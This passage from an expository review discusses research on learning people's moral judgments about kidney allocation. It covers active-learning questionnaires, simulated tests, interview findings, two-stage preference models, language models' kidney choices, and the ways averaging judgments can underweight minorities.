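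The uncertainty is measured as entropy, which is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. Suppose half of the plausible models give patient A a 95% chance of being chosen and the other half give patient B a 95% chance. The overall prediction is 50–50, or 1 bit, but knowing the right model would leave only 0.29 bits, so the answer should provide an average of 0.71 bits of information about which model is right. If every plausible model gives A a 50% chance, the uncertainty is 1 bit even when the right model is known, so the answer provides no information about which model is right.

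### Tests on simulated people

Keswani and his co-authors tested both rules on simulated people, 50 for each setting. Patients usually had 3 to 15 features, and each simulated person answered 5 to 50 questions. Most of the simulated people used a linear utility function with weights drawn at random between −1 and 1. They measured how often the fitted model agreed with the simulated person on 1,000 new comparisons. The baseline used random questions and fitted the same kind of linear model, so only the choice of questions differed.

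With stable, noiseless, linear preferences, both rules beat random questions in every case. The researchers then broke these assumptions one at a time:

| Problem | Bayesian rule vs. random questions | Boundary rule vs. random questions |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences change early, 5 features | Usually ahead again within 10–20 questions | Slower to recover |
| Preferences change late and sharply, 10 features | Same or worse | Same or worse |
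| Person uses thresholds | Slightly better with many features, otherwise same or worse | Same or worse with few features |
| A few feature interactions | Better after 30 questions | Better after 30 questions |
| Much of the person's information is missing | Little or no advantage | Little or no advantage |
| Noise in the response | Better, even when noise is high | Better only when noise is low |
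| Noise in the weights | About the same | About the same |

Each simulated person's preferences changed once, at question 10, 20 or 30. Some people narrowed their attention to a single feature, some widened it from one feature to all of them, and some switched to weights unrelated to their earlier ones.

The example of the five-year rate suggests why active learning can then do worse than random questions. Suppose the person stops caring about dependents at question 20 and considers only life-years. The earlier answers skew the model's estimate under any method, but in active learning they also skew the choice of questions. The boundary rule keeps selecting trades near five years per dependent, and when the person picks the patient with more life-years, that answer fits a rate just below five almost as well as a rate of zero. Random questions also include lopsided pairs, such as 12 years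 and no dependents against 10 years and four dependents. These would reveal the change much faster, because the old model predicts that the person will choose the second patient.

The size of the change matters too. When people narrowed their attention to their top four features, or widened it from four to all, both rules recovered well and beat random questions. In the later kidney study, people with stable answers gradually relied more on their most important feature, which is probably closer to these mild changes than to a switch to unrelated weights. The runs also stopped at 50 questions, so a person who changed at question 30 had given more answers under the old preferences than under the new ones. Keswani and his co-authors expect active learning to recover eventually.

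**The wrong kind of model.** *Model misspecification* is a mismatch between how a person decides and every model in the hypothesis class. The learner always fitted a linear model, but some simulated people used small decision trees, which can represent thresholds such as "over 50." Others used interactions, such as giving dependents more weight when the patient is young, or relied on features that the learner couldn't see. (Evidence that real people do such things comes mostly from interviews.)

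Active learning can do no more than find the best linear model faster. Suppose someone cares whether a patient has any dependents but not how many. Their choices between a patient with no dependents and a patient with one suggest a high weight per dependent, while their choices between one and three suggest a weight of zero. Asking more questions near the current estimate won't help, because there is no single weight to find. Keswani and his co-authors also point to earlier evidence that data collected by active learning are tied to the model used to select the questions, so they may be less useful for fitting a different model, such as a decision tree.

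Some preferences can't be learned from pairwise questions, however the questions are chosen. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) consider a person who mainly wants benefits spread evenly but also slightly favors their own family. For this person, who should get one benefit depends on who gets the others, and a question about a single case leaves that out. In their model, the wish for equality cancels out of the answers. Even with unlimited answers, the algorithm learns only the preference for family, and it recommends a rule that gives everything to relatives.

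Response noise adds a random amount to the difference between the two scores, so it mostly changes answers when the scores are close. Preference noise redraws the weights around a fixed average before each question, as if a dependent were worth six years in one case and four in the next. When the response noise had a standard deviation of 2 points on the score scale, the Bayesian rule began to outperform random questions after as few as 20 comparisons. At nearly every level of preference noise, neither rule had an advantage over random questions.

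The formulas suggest a reason. Response noise is the same size however much the patients differ, so asking about very different patients can overcome it. Suppose the model values a dependent at five life-years when the true rate is four, and the person's weight on a life-year is 0.1. The model would score five extra years and one dependent equally, and likewise 25 years and five dependents. But the person's scores differ by 0.1 in the first pair and 0.5 in the second. Under the Bradley–Terry model, they would choose the extra years 52% of the time in the first pair and 62% in the second, so the second pair gives more information about the model's error. The Bayesian rule favors such pairs because its uncertainty about the scores grows with the differences between the patients. The boundary rule ignores the size of these differences, which may be why it does worse when response noise is high.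 Under preference noise, larger differences also magnify the variation in the weights, so neither rule can overcome the noise this way.

The noise levels aren't directly comparable, though. If features are spread evenly from 1 to 10, as the set-up implies, preference noise disturbs the score difference in a typical random pair about four times as much as response noise at the same setting. Some of the contrast may therefore come from the amount of noise rather than its kind.

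### Are the most informative questions too hard?

Both rules tend to ask about close calls, where people contradict themselves most, so an adaptive survey could collect a person's least reliable answers. The response-noise result limits this worry, because that noise is also worst for close calls and the Bayesian rule still beat random questions. BALD subtracts the expected inconsistency when scoring a question, so difficulty alone doesn't make it choose a question. Similarly, *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) cites an earlier finding that questions chosen for information gain, as in BALD, helped the model learn faster and were easier to answer than questions chosen by "volume removal," which tries to eliminate as many candidate models as possible.

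The simulation treats people's errors as random, but a torn person might instead fall back on a habit. Flanigan and Si tested this using a BALD learner that modeled errors as ordinary Bradley–Terry noise and simulated people who weighed five features. When torn or indifferent, some of these people chose at random, some went by the most important feature that decided between the candidates, and some chose the candidate most like themselves.

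The errors in the learned weights reached 14–24% of the maximum possible. In 38 of 40 runs, the weights overstated how much people who fell back on their top feature cared about it. The resulting decisions were still good on average, losing only 0.5–2.6% of the typical range between the best and worst choice. In the worst case, the loss was 17–39% of the largest such range. Forced answers may therefore be acceptable for predicting most choices, but researchers should be more careful about using the weights to infer what a person values.

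Letting people say that they can't decide would avoid some of this and could also speed up learning. Choosing A shows only that A probably scores higher, while "I can't decide" can show that the scores are close, which limits the weights from both sides. At a moderate level of indecision, the learner that used these reports had a weight error below 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 2, after about 25 questions. After 100 questions its error was 0.014, compared with 0.16 for forced choices with well-behaved noise and 0.34 for a learner that discarded the undecided answers. Having people distinguish being torn from being indifferent made almost no difference.

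These results depend on people reporting indecision honestly, and Flanigan and Si acknowledge that some might use the option to avoid thinking. But the indecision itself seems real. Flanigan and Si looked at transcripts of the 20 interviews from *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), a study by Keswani and others in which each person talked through three kidney choices. Eighteen of the 20 showed signs of indecision at least once, such as going back and forth or saying the choice was hard. One said of a case, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

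### Repairs and their costs

When a person's preferences are unstable, Keswani and his co-authors suggest ignoring the first few answers, or giving older answers less weight, so that the algorithm chooses questions based mainly on recent answers. This uses up the questions that active learning was supposed to save. It is also the wrong fix if the later answers changed because the person was tired, and choices alone can't show whether tiredness was the cause.

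To address misspecification, Keswani and his co-authors suggest a wider hypothesis class, perhaps one that combines linear models with trees, or one that allows interactions between features and penalizes unnecessary ones. Eight features have 28 possible pairwise interactions, so including them all increases the number of weights from 8 to 36, and the larger model will usually need more answers. They say that choosing questions efficiently over such a class, while handling noise and instability, is still an open problem.

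A survey could also include some random questions. If the model's predictions on these get worse over time, the person's preferences may have changed. If they are poor from the start, the model may be the wrong kind. As a related precaution, the survey could vary how similar the options are. In *From Weights to Words* (2026), 450 people judged moral dilemmas in which some pairs of options were similar and others contrasting. They then judged a summary of the preferences the model had inferred, which gave them a chance to spot errors that their choices alone might not reveal.

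### Evidence from real people

*Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues, 2023) provides the strongest evidence for active learning with real people. In the study, 193 people compared policies for giving scarce critical-care beds to COVID-19 patients. Each person answered ten adaptive questions and ten random ones, in either order, with unrelated puzzles in between. The program then recommended one policy based on each set of answers, and the person chose between the two. Of the 155 who had a preference, 94 chose the policy from the adaptive questions and 61 chose the other. That is a real advantage from only ten questions, given that the model had 16 policy features to weigh.

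Johnston and colleagues didn't directly test either of the rules in the 2024 simulations, though. They used a "robust" rule, which picks the question that most improves the recommended policy under the least favorable weights still consistent with the answers. People could also say they were indifferent. The survey took six and a half minutes on average, which left little time for preferences to change.

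Other studies give weaker support. *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (Srivastava, Heidari and Krause, 2019) used adaptive questions to find which of four definitions of fairness best matched a person's judgments of pairs of algorithms. About 20 adaptive questions were as effective as at least 600 random ones, but that comparison used simulated participants who each followed one of the four definitions. When the study tested 100 real people in each of two scenarios, 14% in one and 24% in the other didn't clearly fit any definition. This suggests noise or misspecification, which the method at least revealed instead of forcing everyone into a category.

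A language model can also write the questions. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 question people for five minutes on three topics, including when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and then predict their judgments. On the moral topic, its predictions were better than when it asked nothing, but the improvement over having people write a paragraph about their views was not statistically significant. With only 20 to 30 people for each method and topic, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. The model's questions didn't noticeably shift people's later judgments, which is some evidence against the worry that adaptive questions create the preferences they measure.

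None of these studies tested whether adaptive or random questions produce models that better predict real people's moral judgments in new cases. Keswani and his co-authors called for studies that collect answers to both kinds of questions, and warned that such studies would be slow and expensive. For kidney allocation, people should judge the new cases some days after answering the questions, so that the test includes the changes in their answers that make active learning risky.

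## Can a model reproduce how people reach moral decisions?

The kidney studies rest on an argument for building people's moral judgments into AI systems:

1. People affected by a decision should have a say in the values behind it.
2. Researchers can learn those values by asking people to judge cases.
3. A model fitted to the answers can then help with decisions that people can't make themselves, or can't make well.

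Keswani and his co-authors also think that, to be trusted in moral matters, a model should choose the same patient as a person would and reach that choice in roughly the way the person does. The second requirement is called *process alignment*.

### The case for modeling moral judgment

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, argue that the public should have a say in who gets a kidney because it pays for public hospitals and may have valid concerns that experts overlook. The public and experts do seem to disagree. Transplant centers mostly consider medical compatibility, age, health, organ quality and waiting time, while many people in the group's surveys also wanted to consider whether patients had dependents, had committed violent crimes or had behaved in ways that caused their kidney disease.

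The researchers first ask people which features should and shouldn't matter. They edit the list, have new people check it, and then pose cases in which the features conflict. They use conflicts because people are better at naming relevant features than at saying how much weight each should get.

The researchers have modest help in mind. A transplant surgeon told them about being woken at 3 a.m. with a few minutes to decide which patient would get a dead donor's kidney. A model trained on the surgeon's earlier judgments could predict what the surgeon would say when rested and well informed. If the prediction differed from the surgeon's first thought, the surgeon would have a reason to stop and reflect, or to call the ethics committee if there was time, but would still make the decision.

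Conitzer (2024), in *Why should we ever automate moral decision making?*, discusses cases where people can't simply handle the moral part of a decision themselves. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors, and the number of possible sets of swaps grows exponentially. A committee could choose from a shortlist, but an algorithm has to draw it up, and if the algorithm ignores moral considerations, the shortlist may leave out the best option. Conitzer adds that a hospital can test an algorithm for bias before using it, and that nobody can bribe it. Much of that benefit disappears if staff can overrule the algorithm freely, so he suggests that overruling it might require a supermajority of human judges.

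He doesn't claim that these benefits outweigh the risks. He thinks learning from human judgments is perhaps the most promising approach for now, because there is no widely accepted mathematical theory of ethics to program in. *Moral AI* (2024), a book for general readers by Schaich Borg, Sinnott-Armstrong and Conitzer, discusses the wider question of whether computers can understand morality.

### Twenty people thinking aloud

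For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani and his co-authors interviewed 20 US laypeople in 2024. Each person said which features of a patient should matter, then talked through three comparisons between two patients. The first comparison used two features the person had called relevant, one favoring each patient. The other two were the same for everyone and came from the controversial cases in Study Two of the first stability paper. The interviewees split 14 to 6 on one of these and 12 to 8 on the other.

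Ten of the 20 interviewees used thresholds or treated features in some other non-linear way. One saw dependents as "more binary," because a child losing a parent is terrible whether or not there is a second child. Two others thought dependents mattered only if the dependents or the patient were young. Another put years of life first and would look at dependents next, but "only if the first factor is close."

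No linear model can describe this last interviewee's choices. Suppose they consider a gap of less than three years close. They will prefer one extra dependent to two extra years of life, so a dependent must be worth more than two years. But they will also prefer five extra years to three extra dependents, so a dependent must be worth less than 1⅔ years. Fitting a linear model to their answers would produce a compromise rate between dependents and years, which would imply a trade-off they never make.

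Four people changed an opinion during the interview. One said working hours shouldn't matter, then found themselves using hours as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Six expressed uncertainty about their judgments, though the later study of the same transcripts found signs of indecision in 18, so the number depends heavily on what counts as uncertainty.

These explanations may not be why people chose as they did. Someone can pick a patient on instinct and then find a respectable reason, and the interviewers couldn't detect considerations that people left out. When the interviewers showed participants five strategies, most said that giving each feature a priority weight and adding or comparing the weights fitted them best. That strategy is close to the linear model that their reasoning about particular cases seemed to rule out. Participants could say which features weighed more, but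 couldn't give precise weights.

Thirteen of the 20 interviewees thought AI could be useful for allocating kidneys, and 17 urged caution, often recommending that people oversee it or make the final decision. One worried that AI systems "don't think like me" and might rank priorities differently, which is the clearest support in the interviews for process alignment. But three others hoped an AI would be more objective than they were. They suspected themselves of bias, such as favoring patients with children because they were parents themselves. A model that reproduced how these three decide would also reproduce the biases they suspected.

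### A model with two stages

Cousins and colleagues tried to build a model that could represent such reasoning and be easy to inspect. In the first stage, a learned rule turns each feature of a patient into points. The rule might ignore the feature, count it only above a threshold, or give each additional unit fewer points than the last. In the second stage, the model compares the patients' totals.

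They derive this form from conditions, or axioms, on how a person's choices should behave:

- **Order doesn't matter.** Swapping the patients' positions on the screen doesn't change the chance that either one gets the kidney.
- **Comparisons chain together.** The chance of choosing A over C follows from the chance of choosing A over B and the chance of choosing B over C.
- **Every probability occurs.** For any patient and any probability between 0 and 1, there is some other patient whom the person would pass over with exactly that probability.
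- **Features combine simply.** The effect of changing two features follows from the effects of changing each one alone.

A looser version of the last axiom lets some features affect how other features count. The model can then use one rule for life-years if the patient has dependents and another if not.

Given all four axioms, the person's choices must fit the formula

P(A over B) = σ( [h₁(A₁) + h₂(A₂) + …] − [h₁(B₁) + h₂(B₂) + …] )

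Here A₁ is patient A's value on the first feature, h₁ is the rule that turns it into points, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns a lead in points into a probability. If every h is a straight line and σ is the logistic function, this is the linear Bradley–Terry model again.

The researchers simulated five decision-makers to see whether the method could recover a known rule. One gives a point to whichever patient would gain more life-years, a point to each patient with any dependents, and a point to each who has waited more than six years. Suppose patient A would gain 15 years, has no dependents and has waited seven years, while patient B would gain 10 years, has two dependents and has waited three. A scores two points and B scores one. The simulation adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to this one-point difference, so A gets the kidney 84% of the time.

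The fitted two-stage model showed a jump between no dependents and one, and another after six years of waiting. Logistic regression, the usual way to fit a linear model to choices, showed neither jump because it can only fit straight lines. But the two-stage model predicted this decision-maker's choices only slightly better, with 76% accuracy versus 74%. The noise limits how accurate any model can be.

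The real data came from the two small stability studies, in which participants answered an average of more than 300 usable questions each. For each person, the researchers trained the models on 70% of the answers and tested them on the rest. They repeated this 20 times with different random splits.

| Data | Two-stage model | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Study One (15 people) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
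| Study Two (40 people) | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Five simulated decision-makers | 0.89 | 0.85 |

The new model predicts real people's decisions about as well as the old one. Its advantage is larger on simulated data, but the researchers designed those simulated decision-makers to use the kinds of heuristics the model was built for. A standard additive model that also fits a curve to each feature reached 0.88 on the simulated data.

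### What equal accuracy can show

Equal accuracy doesn't show that people weigh features linearly, because the survey in Study One could hardly have distinguished the two models. Every feature had only three values, such as zero, one or two dependents. With three values, a curve can differ from a line only in where it places the middle one, and that difference changes the predicted choice only when the patients are otherwise close.

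Higher accuracy would not have shown that a model follows someone's thinking either. Suppose a person looks at dependents first, uses life-years only to break ties, and considers drinking last, with each feature scored 0, 1 or 2. A linear model with weights of 9, 3 and 1 will predict every one of their choices, although the person never adds anything up. The predictions and choices can differ only when a score falls outside the survey's range. If a new patient scores 4 on life-years, the model gives them 12 points for it, more than the 9 it gives another patient for having a dependent, while the person would still choose the patient with the dependent. A model with the right process is more likely to be right about cases that nobody asked about, which seems a better reason to care about process alignment than the interviewees' mixed feelings.

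The two-stage model has the same weakness, because it also adds up points. It can't represent the interviewee who checks whether the years are close, either. If three patients would gain 10, 12 and 14 years and have two, one and no dependents, an interviewee with a three-year margin prefers the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. A model that gives each patient a single total can't produce these circular preferences. One of the five simulated decision-makers counts how many features favor each patient, which can also produce circular preferences. It was the only one for which the two-stage model didn't beat the baselines.

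When fitting the model, the researchers also required each rule to only rise or only fall. The weight scale in these cases includes both underweight and obese patients, so the model can't represent someone who prefers a patient of normal weight to either.

Cousins and colleagues say their axioms describe an "ideal" process, the one a person would want to follow, and acknowledge that real decisions depart from it. On that view, circular preferences are a mistake that the person might be glad to have corrected. But a model that corrects people's mistakes doesn't reproduce how they decide, and someone has to check that they accept the corrections.

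Nobody has yet checked whether these models reproduce how people reach moral decisions. For one real participant, the fitted rules suggest that life-years counted only when a patient had no dependents. The participant could have been asked whether that was true. The model's accuracy for this person was 78%, compared with 76% for logistic regression, and both figures varied by four or five points between splits, so the choices alone don't show whether the person followed those rules. The researchers call for user studies of whether people understand and trust these models. Such a study could also ask each participant to judge pairs of patients on which the two models disagree.

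### Language models as a shortcut

A hospital could ask a language model for moral judgments instead of surveying people. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gave language models the same kidney cases that people had judged in earlier studies. The models mostly agreed with people when one patient was clearly the better choice, but often differed when people were divided. When the patients differed only in their number of dependents, Claude 3.5 Haiku favored the one with fewer, unlike most people. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, whatever the patients' health or drinking habits, while people sometimes made exceptions. The models also rarely chose to flip a coin when given that option. Current models are much more advanced than those tested and might choose differently.

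Across 14 cases, about 17% of people's answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2–6% of the models' answers. The human answers came from many people, while each model answered repeatedly, and one person's repeated answers would also vary less than a crowd's. The difference still matters if a hospital uses a single model to represent a public whose members disagree.

Training on people's answers improved a language model's predictions, but a much simpler model did just as well. After learning from 30 answers by each of 132 people, the open model Qwen-3-14B predicted their other answers with 77% accuracy, up from 58% before training. A decision tree trained on the same answers reached 78%.

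### What if people's judgments are wrong?

*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objects to treating the average moral judgment as the correct one. In a famous contest, the average of a crowd's guesses was very close to an ox's measured weight, but there is no similar measurement to check moral judgments against. In parts of Europe, most people hold anti-Roma views, and a model trained on their judgments could learn that prejudice.

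Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg reply that researchers can correct the judgments before using them. Nearly everyone in their preliminary surveys said that race, gender and religion shouldn't affect who gets a kidney, so hiding those features only holds people to their own standards. To correct for ignorance, researchers can give some people more information, measure how much their answers change, and predict what everyone would say with the same information. The idea comes from US Supreme Court justice Thurgood Marshall, who argued that Americans would reject the death penalty if they were better informed about it. To check for confusion, researchers can describe patients by three, six or nine features and see whether people's priorities change.

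This works for prejudices that people disown. Some people who openly think that Roma patients deserve less may change their minds when they learn more, but others won't, and nothing in their own standards then justifies removing the prejudice. Someone else has to rule it out, for reasons that don't come from the survey. The first premise therefore needs a limit. People should have a say, but some protections for patients shouldn't depend on the survey results.

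Hiding a feature also doesn't remove related information from the other features. Postal codes carry information about race and wealth, and three interviewees opposed using criminal records because of existing systemic bias. Such effects are at least easier to find in a model than in a surgeon, because researchers can run thousands of test cases on the model and compare how often it favors Black and white patients who are otherwise alike.

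In the Templeton World Charity Foundation interview *Can Artificial Intelligence Help Us Be More Moral?*, Sinnott-Armstrong says that "we haven't got it all right yet" and that the aim is to use machines to get a little better. He doesn't expect to remove every error. That is a fair answer if the alternative is a tired surgeon or a hurried committee, since they have prejudices too. It is weaker if the model leads people to stop questioning views they might otherwise have outgrown.

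### What if people disagree?

A hospital that wants one policy has to combine models of many people's judgments. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) combined models of 1.3 million people, using their answers to questions about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. It learned linear weights for each person and averaged the weights across people.

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, show that averaging people's weights gives a minority less than its share. They consider two groups, each made up of people with identical weights, and treat each group's weights as an arrow of length 1. If the pairs to be judged are spread evenly in all directions, the share on which the groups disagree is proportional to the angle between their arrows. The average arrow lies closer to the majority's, and the closer it lies,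 the less often the result matches the minority's judgment.

If the minority is 30% of the population and the arrows are at right angles, the average arrow is about 23° from the majority's, so the minority wins 23/90, or 26%, of the disputed cases. If the arrows are 150° apart, it wins only about one in eight. A minority's participation therefore counts for less when its values differ more from everyone else's.

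The problem gets worse if people answer strategically. The majority can exaggerate its position just enough to cancel the minority's influence, and Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever the groups reach a stable outcome (a pure-strategy equilibrium), the majority wins every disputed case. The proof assumes that people report their weights directly and know the size of each group. Strategic answering seems unlikely in an anonymous survey about imaginary patients, but more likely once a real hospital announces that it will use the results.

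Other ways of combining views have their own problems. Taking the median of each weight removes the incentive to lie in this setting, but the majority always wins, even when everyone is honest. Using the weights of one person drawn at random also removes this incentive, and it gives the minority its exact share on average. But if the hospital draws once, it ignores everyone else's views, and if it draws again for each kidney, it can decide two identical cases differently.

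The surgeon's assistant avoids the problem by modeling only the surgeon, but this gives up the first premise, since the patients and the public no longer have a say. A shared policy can't avoid the problem this way. Feffer and colleagues conclude that a better formula won't be enough and that people with conflicting values also need ways to debate them. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* similarly suggests citizens' assemblies, in which a selected group discusses a policy and tries to agree. Individual models could be useful there even if nobody averages them, because two members could use them to see whether they disagree about how much dependents should count or about whether dependents should count at all.
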